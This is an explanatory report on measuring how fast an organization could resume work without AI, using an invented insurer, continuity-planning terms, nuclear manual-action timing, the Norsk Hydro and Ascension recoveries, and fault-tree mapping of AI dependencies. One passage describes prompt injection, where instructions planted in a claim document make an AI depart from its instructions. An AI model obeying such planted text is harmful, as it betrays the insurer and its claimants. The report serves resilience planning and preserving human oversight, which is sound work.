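# Measuring how quickly an organization could resume operations without AI

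## What it means to be able to work without AI

Reversibility is an organization's ability to go back to doing its work without AI, at an acceptable level and within an acceptable time. If an organization has to switch off an AI that does work people used to do, someone must say how long it will take before people can do that work acceptably again. Few organizations publish a figure for this.

Many organizations now have reason to measure how quickly they could resume operations without AI. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) describes AI as operational infrastructure for many businesses, used in routine administration, customer service and high-level decisions. About three quarters of UK financial services firms were using AI by late 2024, according to an official survey that the Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Shelby cites in *The AI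 Resilience Gap* (2026).

Before adopting AI, a hypothetical insurer employed 400 claims handlers, who each settled 5 claims a day, for a total of 2,000. AI now settles all 2,000, and the insurer has a staff of 100. Sixty of them are certified to settle claims unaided, meaning that a current assessment has shown they can, and each can settle 4 a day. The insurer has decided that it must always settle at least 400 urgent claims a day. If the AI stopped this morning, the 60 certified staff could settle 240 claims today, provided they were all at work and could start immediately. That is 12% of the usual volume and 160 fewer than the required minimum. To meet that minimum, the insurer would need 100 certified people, 40 more than it has.

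### Repair, replacement and taking the work back

After an AI system stops, service can resume in three ways that are easy to confuse: the provider repairs the system, another provider's AI replaces it, or people take back the work.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time on the morning of September 3, 2026, and their recovery is an example of repair. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called the simultaneous failure unusual, though single outages are common. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed a routing error after about half an hour, but more errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure fault and said the effects had ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Customers could do little except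 wait, because they could not restore the systems themselves.

Replacing an AI model or provider takes more work from the customer. Shelby calls an AI dependency (a step, tool or supplier in an essential service that relies on an AI model) "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. The time this takes is the switching time. A short switching time is useful, but it measures only how quickly the firm can replace one AI with another.

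Cases of people taking work back are rarer, but there have been some in 2026. Ford had let veteran engineers go as it handed vehicle quality checks to automated systems. In June it put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality, according to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) also names the payments company Klarna. These are imperfect examples of reversibility because the companies rehired in response to disappointing results and did not face the deadline that a sudden loss of the AI would set. Putting engineers back on quality is also not the same as running the checks with the automated systems off.

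An organization can find out whether humans could resume control only by having them take the work back. Suppose the insurer's AI fails for three hours and then recovers. The 60 certified handlers may have settled a few claims in that time, or none. Switching to a second provider's model the next day would reveal nothing more about whether they could do the work. An organization could build up a long record of fast repairs and smooth switches between AI systems with a staff that can no longer settle claims, and its managers would then be unable to do without AI.

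Ordinary output figures would not reveal the problem either, because the insurer still settles 2,000 claims a day, as before. The 2026 paper *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that firms which hollow out their human base may keep up throughput while losing the capacity to recover. Shelby describes a similar case, in which a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions and a staffed contact centre serves as the backup. The assistant's failure is a manageable risk as long as the centre can absorb the calls. The greater danger is that the firm sees the centre idle and cuts it below the size needed to take over.

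Taking over from AI also requires information and authority, as well as enough staff. For software work, the 2026 paper *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* calls this wider requirement "takeoverability", which it defines as whether a newly authorized party can establish the current state of the system, obtain the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents (AI programs that act on their own), restore service and assume responsibility. For the insurer, this would mean finding out which claims the AI had left half settled, and giving handlers the authority to make payments that the AI used to make.

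### Reasons for switching off

An outage is the mildest reason for working without AI, since the provider is usually trying to end it quickly. A withdrawal can last longer, and a supplier may withdraw a model because of a government order or for its own reasons. On Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. The company said it had received the directive that afternoon, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It disabled the models for everyone, as AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Fable had been on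 wide release for less than a week and access to Mythos was tightly limited, so the episode cannot have tested many customers' ability to work without AI. It is better evidence of how little notice customers can get, since they had a few hours at most before the models became unavailable for nineteen days.

The hardest case is an AI that keeps running but departs from what people told it to do. An attacker can cause this by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the AI reads, such as a document attached to a claim. A model can also go wrong without an attacker. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps returning answers on time and in the right format, but the answers become less and less correct. No status page shows an outage, so the organization has to notice the fault and decide for itself to switch the AI off.

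Whether managers shut down a suspect AI system depends on how much of the work people can do without it. If staff can settle only 240 of 400 urgent claims by hand, managers have a strong motive to leave the system running. Repairing or replacing it takes time, because they should find out why it went wrong before restarting it and check any replacement before trusting it with payments. If staff can do the work by hand, managers have time to investigate the fault and check a replacement.

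### The vocabulary of continuity planning

Continuity planning, the discipline of keeping services going through fires, floods and computer failures, already has names for much of this. It starts with a business impact analysis, which international standards define as a process of analysing the impact of a disruption on the organization over time. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary collects these definitions. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the analysis into three steps. Planners work out which processes a system supports and how long each could be down, then list the people, equipment and data needed to resume them, then rank what to restore first. At the insurer, this analysis would separate the 400 urgent claims from the 1,600 that can wait.

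The minimum service is the lowest output and quality that the organization has decided it must maintain. The standards call it the minimum business continuity objective. For the insurer, it is the 400 urgent claims a day.

A recovery time objective is a target for how soon something must be working again. In the international standard, it applies to an activity, which must resume at a specified minimum capacity. In NIST's definition, it applies to a system resource, such as a server, and is the longest that resource can be unavailable before the harm becomes unacceptable. A plan that uses NIST's definition can therefore have a target for restoring the AI but none for how soon people must be settling claims again.

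NIST sets the objective below a "maximum tolerable downtime", the longest outage the responsible official will accept for the whole process. In its worked example, which uses invented figures, invoicing can be down for 72 hours and report preparation for 30, while the computers that support these processes have objectives of 12 to 36 hours. The objective must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime because work piles up while a system is down and takes time to clear. Two days without AI would leave the insurer with 3,520 unsettled claims, even with all 60 certified handlers working.

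A recovery time objective is the time within which an organization intends to resume operations. The recovery time achieved is how long it actually takes, measured in a drill or a real disruption. A plan that promises manual claims handling within 24 hours, for example, is not evidence that anyone has done it. The software company Splunk, in *Recovery Point Objective (RPO) vs. Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, calls the achieved time "recovery time actual" and recommends recording it in tests so that planners can compare it with the objective.

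Impact tolerance is a term from financial regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, defines it as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metric. A firm can find this limit by judging the harm from longer and longer outages until one would threaten the firm's soundness or, at an insurer, the protection of policyholders. The firm may combine time with volume, by stating that it will not tolerate running below a certain percentage of normal capacity for a specified period. The invented insurer's tolerance could take that form, because its minimum service is 20% of its normal volume.

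Two features of the rule suit the AI case. Firms must set the tolerance without regard to the cause or probability of the disruption, so a government order counts the same as a power cut. They must also be able to stay within the tolerance whether or not they use third parties to deliver the service, so an AI provider's failure does not excuse exceeding it. The regulator accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot confirm the integrity of its data.

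Shelby objects that a tolerance expressed only in time misses the way AI tends to fail. A model that scores credit applications may become steadily less accurate as a firm takes on a new kind of customer. The service never goes down, so the firm never records a breach. Shelby would have firms also set a tolerance for correctness, deciding in advance how wrong a model may be before they treat it as failed.

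### What "without AI" leaves in place

In manual operation, people do the work without AI but may still use ordinary software such as spreadsheets and databases. The insurer's handlers would keep their telephones, the policy database and the payment system, and would lose only the AI that reads claims and decides what to pay. In older continuity planning, "manual" meant working without the computer as well. An early NIST bulletin lists three interim measures after a disruption: moving computer systems to another site, recovering their functions on other equipment, or performing those functions by manual methods. An old paper procedure may therefore be a poor guide to how people would work today with everything except the AI.

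Conventional software can also carry on a service by itself. If the insurer kept a fixed set of rules that automatically paid small, simple claims, this would be a non-AI fallback, meaning any way of continuing without AI, whether through people or conventional software. Shelby groups manual processes and rules engines together as "degradable", in contrast to "irreducible" dependencies, which have no workable fallback. That grouping is sensible for keeping customers served but too broad for judging whether people could resume the work, since a rules engine can run for years without anyone practising the judgement that a disputed claim needs.

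### Institutions that no longer need people

Being able to take work back from AI may also help people keep their influence over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well in part because they need them. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does this work, people lose their implicit influence, and their explicit influence weakens too. The paper compares this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources, depend little on taxing their citizens, and so have less need to heed them.

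The argument requires only competition, not power-seeking AI or a sudden leap in capability, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the states that might restrain them, and the culture that might restrain those states, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They add that a state that distributes the profits of AI gains leverage over the citizens who live on them. The argument also bears directly on reversibility, because once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, which may decline before the AI arrives.

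This argument links several plausible mechanisms and is supported by an analogy with oil states, but it is hard to say how strong each link is. It also depends on whether institutions need people, while reversibility concerns whether people are able to do the work. The insurer could keep 100 certified handlers in reserve without needing them on an ordinary day. They would not have the influence that 400 indispensable handlers once had, but they would preserve the option for managers, regulators and courts to have the AI switched off.

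Kulveit and colleagues call for measurement and suggest indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These would track how much activity and decision-making has moved to AI, but not whether people could take it back. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They point to theories that, past some threshold, the skills and institutions needed to reclaim decisions may no longer exist. They recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

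### Four candidate measures

Four measures could help an organization make that assessment:

- Time to manual operation is the time from losing or switching off the AI until people deliver the minimum service.
- The number of AI dependencies in critical paths counts the places where AI sits in a chain of steps that must all work for an essential service to reach its users.
- The share of processes with tested manual procedures counts only written instructions that people have carried out without AI in a drill, with a recorded result.
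- The number of people certified for each function counts those who have shown in a current assessment that they can perform it without AI.

Each of these measures adapts an older practice: timed recovery tests, the resource mapping that British financial regulators already require, continuity exercises, and the licensing of pilots and reactor operators. None is an established measure of reversibility. The hypothetical insurer so far has only one of its four figures, the number of people certified to settle claims, which is 60.

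## Time to manual operation

Time to manual operation ends when people deliver the minimum service. Without stricter rules for starting and stopping the clock, two auditors watching the insurer lose its AI could report very different figures. One might start the clock when a manager orders handlers to take over and stop it an hour later, when the first handler settles a claim. The other might start it when the AI fails and stop it weeks later, when handlers reach 400 urgent claims a day.

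Time to manual operation is still a proposed measure for AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends that organizations rehearse periods when an AI tool is unavailable or producing poor output, and track recovery time alongside near misses and overrides. It reports no measured times. The most useful methods for measuring this come from nuclear power, and the closest real cases are failures of ordinary computer systems.

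### When the clock starts and stops

In an outage, the clock should start at the first failed request in the computer log, and in a deliberate shutdown, when the AI is switched off. The start is harder to identify when a model goes wrong while still running, because people may discover the fault long after it began. Auditors can then recheck old decisions to find when errors passed the agreed limit. If they cannot find that moment, they should start from the last check that the AI passed. Under that rule, an insurer that checks a sample of claims every Friday and finds a fault would have to count the whole preceding week, which gives it a reason to check more often.

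The same ambiguity arose in comments on a draft about manual action by nuclear reactor operators (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 2008). A reviewer asked of a time limit, "Less than 30 minutes from what?", wanting to know whether the time ran from the start of the event or from its detection.

To decide when to stop the clock, auditors need a minimum output, a maximum error rate and a period over which staff must sustain both. The insurer's clock could stop on the first of five consecutive working days on which handlers settle at least 400 urgent claims, with errors in no more than 2% of a sample that other handlers recheck. The five days and the 2% are arbitrary, but the insurer must fix them in advance. Otherwise it could reach 400 for a single day by using overtime, picking easy claims or approving everything. Claims that a rules engine settles should not count, because they show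 only that the insurer has a non-AI fallback.

If staff never reach the minimum, the entry should be "not reached", followed by the highest output they sustained. For the insurer today, that output is 240 of 400. Each service needs its own entry because an average across services would hide a failure like this one.

### The stages of taking work back

Splitting the time into stages shows where it goes. The insurer could record them as follows.

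| Stage | Ends when | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | A responsible person knows the AI is unusable | Alert or error report |
| Deciding to revert | Someone with authority orders manual work | Time of the order |
| Assembling people and data | Handlers are at their desks with the open claims | Attendance and access logs |
| Starting work | A handler settles the first claim | Payment record |
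| Reaching minimum service | The first of the five qualifying days begins | Daily counts and error checks |
| Clearing the backlog | No overdue urgent claims remain | Claims register |

An outage is usually obvious within minutes, but silent degradation can last for weeks. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, the NRC's 2007 guidance on responding to fires at nuclear plants, addresses a similar problem, which is that operators are more likely to miss an equipment change that triggers no alarm. It recommends measures such as posting someone to watch the equipment or writing frequent checks into the procedure. The insurer could similarly have people recheck some AI-processed claims every day.

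Managers may delay reverting to manual operation because they expect a quick repair. They will often be right, as they would have been in the outages of September 3, 2026, which ended within hours. The decision also takes longer when nobody is sure who may give the order. The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they have located a fire, from reactive ones, which they take only after diagnosing a fault in the equipment. The insurer could adopt a preventive rule under which handlers take over once the AI has been down for two hours, whatever repair time the provider expects.

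Assembling people takes longer if they are on leave or have other duties in the same emergency. A nuclear plant is not allowed to count a member of its fire brigade as the operator who will work the valves during a fire. The insurer should likewise not count a handler who would be answering calls from worried customers. Sorting out half-settled claims and payment permissions takes more time, and handlers may then find that their instructions describe screens that no longer exist.

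The time needed to reach the minimum service depends mainly on how many certified people there are and how fast they work. If there are too few, this stage includes training more, which can take longer than all the earlier stages together. Clearing the backlog comes after the minimum service is reached, so it isn't part of time to manual operation. The organization should report the time it takes separately, because customers are still waiting.

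### The insurer's backlog

Suppose the insurer notices the failure at once and its 60 certified handlers start the same morning. They settle 240 urgent claims a day while 400 arrive, so the backlog grows by 160 a day. If certifying 60 more people takes 30 working days, the backlog reaches 4,800. The insurer can then settle 480 claims a day, 80 more than arrive, so it clears the backlog in another 60 working days, on day 90.

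The general formula for the day on which the backlog clears is:

training time × (new capacity − old capacity) ÷ (new capacity − arrivals)

Here the result is 30 × (480 − 240) ÷ (480 − 400) = 90. It depends heavily on how many people are certified, because only capacity above 400 reduces the backlog.

| More people certified by day 30 | Urgent claims settled a day | Surplus over arrivals | Backlog clears |
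|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 0 | Never |
| 50 | 440 | 40 | Day 150 |
| 60 | 480 | 80 | Day 90 |
| 80 | 560 | 160 | Day 60 |

Time to manual operation is 30 working days in all four rows. But with only 40 more people, the insurer would meet its minimum and still never catch up. If handlers took claims in order of arrival, every new urgent claim would wait 12 working days. The insurer is quite likely to end up in this position, because 60 of its 100 staff are already certified and training the rest would add only 40. To add 60, it would have to find 20 people outside the firm.

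The estimate of 90 days is also optimistic. If ten of the certified handlers stopped settling claims to train the newcomers, the backlog would reach 6,000 and clear on day 105. If instead one in twenty settled claims had to be redone, the insurer would not catch up until about day 122, which is one reason to include an error rate in the measure.

The calculation leaves out the 1,600 less urgent claims that arrive each day. By day 90 the insurer would have cleared its urgent backlog but would have 144,000 other claims waiting. The insurer should state how long it could run at the minimum level of service, since customers may tolerate that level for a week but not for four months.

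### Time available and time required

Whether 30 working days is acceptable depends on the insurer's impact tolerance. Nuclear regulators make this kind of comparison explicitly. After a fire, operators at some US plants may have to leave the control room and work valves and circuit breakers by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The NRC compares the time this takes with the time available, which runs from the cue to act until harm would occur if nobody did. The time taken includes diagnosing the problem, fetching tools, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking the result.

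An action is "feasible" if operators can complete it within the time available. It is "reliable" only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. In NRC's example, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. A single successful drill at the insurer would therefore be weak evidence of reliability.

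The plant measures the time required in a demonstration. An established crew, selected at random, carries out the actions with minimum staffing and the usual procedures. The plant should not choose only from its most recently trained crews or gather equipment in advance. Valve wheels that tend to be stiff should be stiff in the test. The timing should allow for people who would normally be at the far end of the site, and the crew should put on breathing apparatus if a real fire might require it. Operators only talk through actions that would endanger a running reactor. The plant can time these actions during a shutdown or combine several independent estimates.

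Even a careful demonstration is easier than responding to a real fire, so NRC also looks for extra time beyond what the demonstration took. In 2004 it asked a panel of six experts how much extra time would be enough. In one exercise, they considered a hypothetical fire in which two operators had to protect a cooling system, a task assumed to take 24 minutes in a demonstration. After allowing for differences between crews and conditions that a demonstration would miss, the experts put the total at between 28 and 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing one valve, which was assumed to take 4 minutes in the demonstration and which they estimated would take 5 to 14 minutes in a real fire. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three other valves, and the experts raised the base time of 32 minutes to between 43 and 60.

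The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. NRC later abandoned the rule it had wanted this figure for, and its guidance gives the factor of two as an example, not a requirement. The factor is based on expert judgement about tasks lasting around half an hour, so it cannot simply be applied to weeks of claims handling. The method is more transferable. An organization can list what its drill leaves out, estimate the delay from each item and add these delays to the measured time. A later nuclear standard, which GlobalSpec lists with a date of January 2019, also covers tracking such times after a plant has calculated and validated them.

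For the insurer, the time available is its impact tolerance. Suppose it will accept ten working days below 400 urgent claims. If handlers reached 400 in four days in a drill, they could take twice as long in a real event and still be within the limit, but not if the drill took eight days. A drill that took thirty days would exceed the limit even with no allowance for a slower real event. A nuclear plant without enough time for a manual action can change the procedure, for example by adding staff or storing equipment closer to where operators need it. Otherwise it must stop relying on manual action and protect the reactor in another way. The insurer could certify more handlers in advance or have people routinely handle more of the urgent claims.

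The insurer should separately report its planned target, its drill results and the times achieved in real events. A drill shows how one group performed when they probably expected it, and the organizers may end it before a backlog builds up. A real event is better evidence, but it may be years old, and the people who handled it may have left.

### Norsk Hydro on pen and paper

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to return to manual work after a cyberattack on March 19, 2019. The attackers locked thousands of servers and PCs with ransomware, which scrambles files so that the victim will pay to recover them. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published a feature on the attack, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). It describes a 4 a.m. phone call to the company's information security officer. By then, some production lines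 had stopped and other plants were switching to manual operation. The company therefore took hours at most to notice the loss and decide to revert.

Later that day, Norsk Hydro (2019) announced that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual procedures "as far as possible". Its energy and alumina businesses were running normally. Its primary metal plants in Norway kept up normal production with more manual work. The worst affected division was Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shaped profiles. Several of its plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems.

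On March 21 Norsk Hydro put Extruded Solutions at about 50% of normal capacity, with some deliveries coming from stock. By March 26 three of the division's units were producing at 70–80%, but Norsk Hydro described a fourth, Building Systems, as almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* put Building Systems at about 20% of capacity. The company reported that a day later Building Systems was at 40–50% and the other three units were at 80–85%, and that those three had reached around 90% by April 5.

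The time to manual operation in this case depends on what level of service counts as the minimum. The division took about two days to reach 50% of normal capacity, if deliveries from stock are counted, and about a week to reach 70%. Its three stronger units took about seventeen days to reach 90%, while Building Systems was still below 50% a week after the attack. All these times may understate how long recovery by manual work alone would have taken, because engineers were restoring computers throughout, which must account for some of the recovery.

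Finding people who could work by hand depended partly on luck. Briggs reports that retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back and keep production going. On April 12 Norsk Hydro said that output was normal or nearly normal in most operations, but that keeping it there took a lot of extra work from its 35,000 employees. Output figures alone would not have shown this strain, which limits how long people can go on working by hand.

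The office work took longer to recover than the factories. Reporting, billing and invoicing were still late on April 12. The company published its first-quarter results five weeks after the planned date of April 30, according to Business Recorder. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* estimates the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner. The company's *First quarter 2019 Report* (2019) attributes 300–350 million of that to the first quarter, which ended twelve days after the attack.

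The quarter's sales are a less useful measure of the damage. Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes, down from 362,000 a year earlier, but Norsk Hydro said it had planned for somewhat lower volumes before the attack. Anyone measuring a reversion needs to compare output with what the organization would otherwise have produced, and the previous year's figure may be a poor substitute.

### Ascension's five weeks without electronic records

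Ascension, a US health system with 140 hospitals in 19 states, suffered a ransomware attack on May 8, 2024. Healthcare Dive (2024) reported that the attack shut down critical systems and forced ambulances to divert to other hospitals. Ascension's hospitals stayed open using "downtime" procedures, the health-care term for working without the usual computers. Fortune (2024) reported that staff at two Wichita hospitals wrote on paper and announced medical emergencies over loudspeakers because their pagers had failed. Milwaukee-area patients said they were missing CT scans and mammograms and could not refill prescriptions.

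The disruption spread to work that a planner might not expect to depend on medical records. A surgery department worker told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio service, that staff used the record system to get meals to patients and to have rooms cleaned after patients left. A hospital that had practised only its clinical procedures on paper could therefore still have run short of clean rooms. The worker also described colleagues at every level as tired and stressed.

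Ascension restored electronic health records across its network by June 14, 37 days after the attack, and had all its systems back by June 20. Another WPR report shows that it announced the June 14 date in advance, but only once the recovery was well under way and some regions already had their records back, so meeting that date is little evidence of how good its original plan was. The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care* quotes a pharmacy leader at the University of Michigan's health system as saying that most emergency plans allow for one, two or three days. Ascension said its teams had trained for such disruptions but did not answer when asked whether it had prepared for longer ones.

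Ascension still had a backlog after restoring its computers, and warned that patients might temporarily be unable to see information collected since May 8 while it updated their online records. The 37 days are the time it took to restore electronic records, and people were already working by hand during that period. Time to manual operation might have been a few hours for one service and weeks for another, but no one can calculate it from these reports because they do not give the number of patients treated or the error rate.

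### How losing AI would differ

Ransomware disables many tools that would still work if an organization lost only its AI. The insurer's handlers would keep their ordinary software, so they might assemble the information they need much faster than Ascension's staff could. In that respect, both cases may make a return to manual work look slower than it would be after losing only an AI.

These cases probably make the return to manual operation look much faster in another respect, which is likely to matter more. Ascension's nurses had been treating patients the day before the attack, and Norsk Hydro's plant workers had been making aluminium. They lost their usual tools, but they still knew their jobs and there were enough of them to do the work. The insurer has a quarter of its former staff, and some of those who remain may not have settled a claim unaided for years. Even at Norsk Hydro, some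 plants turned to retired people who remembered the paper system.

The two attacks also provide little evidence about how quickly an organization would notice a loss or decide to revert to manual operation. Norsk Hydro's employees found a ransom note on their screens and could not have carried on as usual. Silent degradation of an AI would not force employees to revert in this way.

Both organizations also got their computers back, with Norsk Hydro rebuilding its machines from backups and Ascension's staff able to return to electronic records after five weeks. If a supplier permanently withdrew an AI, or managers decided it was too dangerous to restart, people would have to clear the backlog by hand, and the insurer's 90 days would look more realistic.

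## Finding and counting AI dependencies in critical paths

The insurer's 90-day figure is for losing all its AI at once. It could instead lose a single model or supplier, and to know in advance whether they could still settle enough claims, managers need a map of the critical path for settling them. The insurer's map shows 20 AI dependencies, but only 6 would stop settlement if they failed on their own.

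### Drawing the map

The first step is to choose which services to map. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects British banks and insurers to keep a relatively short list of important services that they provide to identifiable users outside the firm. Payroll therefore doesn't belong on the list, but it is included in the map of any important service that depends on it. The insurer chooses to map how it settles urgent claims.

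Staff then write down every step, from taking on the obligation to delivering the service. The regulator gives the example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk management department clears it, so clearance belongs in the chain. The insurer's customers see only a claim form and a payment, but the chain also includes a fraud check and several other steps in between.

Each step depends on people, data, software and suppliers. The staff who do the work are the best people to ask about these dependencies, because managers may not know everything a system is used for. At Ascension, for example, the medical record system also handled meals and room cleaning.

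Contracts identify direct suppliers but may not show whose AI model a product uses. Public information fills only part of this gap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organizations in the AI industry. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around large model providers, so a small maker of insurance software could easily be missing. A firm therefore has to ask each supplier which models its product uses, who runs them, whether the product works without them, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing them.

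Staff can then mark every AI component on the map, but they need a rule for counting them. The insurer counts a tool and the model inside it as one dependency, and counts a model separately only if several tools share it.

| Step in settling an urgent claim | AI dependencies | Would stop settlement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the claim | 4 | None |
| Reading the documents | 3 | Document reader |
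| Checking the cover | 2 | Policy interpreter |
| Assessing the damage | 4 | Model shared by two photo tools |
| Screening for fraud | 3 | Fraud model |
| Deciding the amount | 2 | Settlement model |
| Approving the payment | 2 | Payment checker |
| Total | 20 | 6 |

In this example, "stop settlement" means the insurer can no longer settle its minimum of 400 urgent claims a day. If an automated step fails, handlers have to settle each claim by hand from start to finish, and the 60 certified handlers can settle only 240 a day. If the software let them do just the failed step and hand the claim back, they might reach 400, and the insurer could shorten its list of six without certifying anyone else.

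### Finding the losses that stop the service

Safety engineers work out which failures matter by drawing a fault tree. They put the failure they want to avoid at the top and the events that could cause it below. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. *Fault Tree Analysis* (2020) describes a hypothetical fire protection system that has an OR gate because it fails if either its detection or its suppression fails. The insurer's seven steps also meet at an OR gate, because settlement stops if any of them fails.

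*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree. A cut set is minimal if no smaller part of it would cause that failure. Losing both the document reader and the fraud model would stop settlement, but that set is not minimal, because either loss alone would stop it. Small minimal cut sets point to vulnerabilities, as *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes, since fewer things have to go wrong.

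*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes MOCUS, one method for finding the smallest combinations of events that cause a failure. It starts with the failure at the top of the fault tree and repeatedly replaces each event with its causes. Causes under an AND gate stay together in one row, and each cause under an OR gate gets its own row. Finally, the analyst deletes every row that contains all the events in a smaller row.

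The insurer's damage assessment shows why this is worth doing. The insurer bought photo tools A and B from different suppliers so that either could cover for the other. At first, the only cut set for the two tools appears to be {A, B}. But both suppliers then disclose that their tools use the same model, M. Now the step fails if A or M fails and B or M fails, which gives four rows:

- {A, B}
- {A, M}
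- {M, B}
- {M}

The second and third rows contain {M}, so the analyst deletes them. The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {M}. Losing model M alone would disable both tools, including the one the insurer thought was its backup.

The full map has eight minimal cut sets. Six are the single components in the table, one is the pair of photo tools, and one is the set of four AI tools that receive claims by web, email, telephone and app. The remaining eight dependencies, such as a translator and a letter writer, appear in none of these sets, so the insurer could lose all eight and still settle 400 urgent claims a day.

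### Why a raw count misleads

The total number of dependencies can rise even when settlement becomes less vulnerable to a single failure. If the insurer bought a second payment checker that used a different model, the total would rise from 20 to 21, while the number of components that could stop settlement on their own would fall from six to five. The total is also easy to manipulate. If a supplier bundled five of the original 20 tools into one "claims platform", the insurer could report 16 dependencies without having changed how it works.

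Counting single points of failure is better, but it does not show how often they fail. Suppose four components must all work, each works 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chain then works about 98% of the time (0.995⁴), so it is down for about seven days a year, even though each component is down for less than two. With all six of the insurer's single points of failure in the chain, it works about 97% of the time and is down for nearly eleven days a year.

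A backup reduces downtime, but much less if it relies on the same model as the main tool. Two independent tools that each work 99.5% of the time would both be down for only about 13 minutes a year. If both rely on a model that is down 0.5% of the time, the insurer should expect at least 44 hours a year without either.

These percentages do not show how long each interruption lasts. Seven days of downtime could be many short outages that the insurer might hardly notice, or a single outage that uses up most of its impact tolerance of ten working days. Past availability is also a poor predictor of a withdrawal by government order.

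Neither the total nor the number of single points of failure measures reversibility. The second payment checker would protect the insurer if the first failed, but handlers would still settle 240 claims a day if managers had to switch off all AI. The insurer should therefore publish that figure with the counts of 20 and 6, the list of components and the counting rule.

### Shelby's matrix

Once a firm has listed its AI dependencies, it can sort them with Shelby's criticality-substitutability matrix, published in July 2026. The matrix grades each dependency by how much an important service relies on it and how easily the firm could continue without it. A dependency is substitutable if another AI could take over with acceptable effort and speed, degradable if a reduced or non-AI path could take over within the service's impact tolerance, and irreducible if nothing could.

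Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it, and check that critical services do not come to rely on it |
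| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The tiers do not mention a dependency that is degradable and has low criticality, though Tier 4 seems the natural place for it.

Shelby works through three invented cases. The customer service assistant backed by a contact centre belongs in Tier 2. A model that monitors payments for suspicious transactions belongs in Tier 1 if the firm has retired the rules engine that the model replaced and has no other non-AI path. Keeping the old rules up to date as a fallback could move the model to Tier 2. In the third case, one provider's model supports the assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Each use might look minor, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the provider failed, so Shelby recommends that the firm assess the provider as well as each use.

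The insurer's settlement model is not "degradable", even though the insurer has people who can settle claims. The insurer would need 30 working days to certify enough of them to reach its minimum, and its tolerance is ten. The model therefore belongs in Tier 1 unless another provider's model could take over in time. The same applies to any model whose manual fallback exists only on paper.

Tier 2 is too broad for measuring reversibility. A firm that could switch to another AI provider but has no one left to do the work would be in the same tier as a firm with a full team of trained staff. A register should therefore record separately whether another AI, conventional software or people could take over, and how much of the work each could handle.

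The matrix is a qualitative proposal, and Shelby illustrates it with stylised cases rather than results from firms. Two assessors could disagree about what counts as "acceptable effort". Shelby suggests developing a score for the effort and time that substitution requires, which would let firms set the boundaries between tiers using measurements.

### What regulators already require

British banks and insurers must already identify and document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls this "mapping". Firms must include resources that third parties provide and should understand how far they rely on their suppliers' subcontractors. They should update the map at least once a year, or sooner after a significant change. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules are broadly consistent with these and also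 include mapping, according to the law firm Farrer & Co (2022).

These rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but they do not require firms to count their AI dependencies. Firms also develop their own mapping methods, so one insurer might count 20 dependencies where another would count 12.

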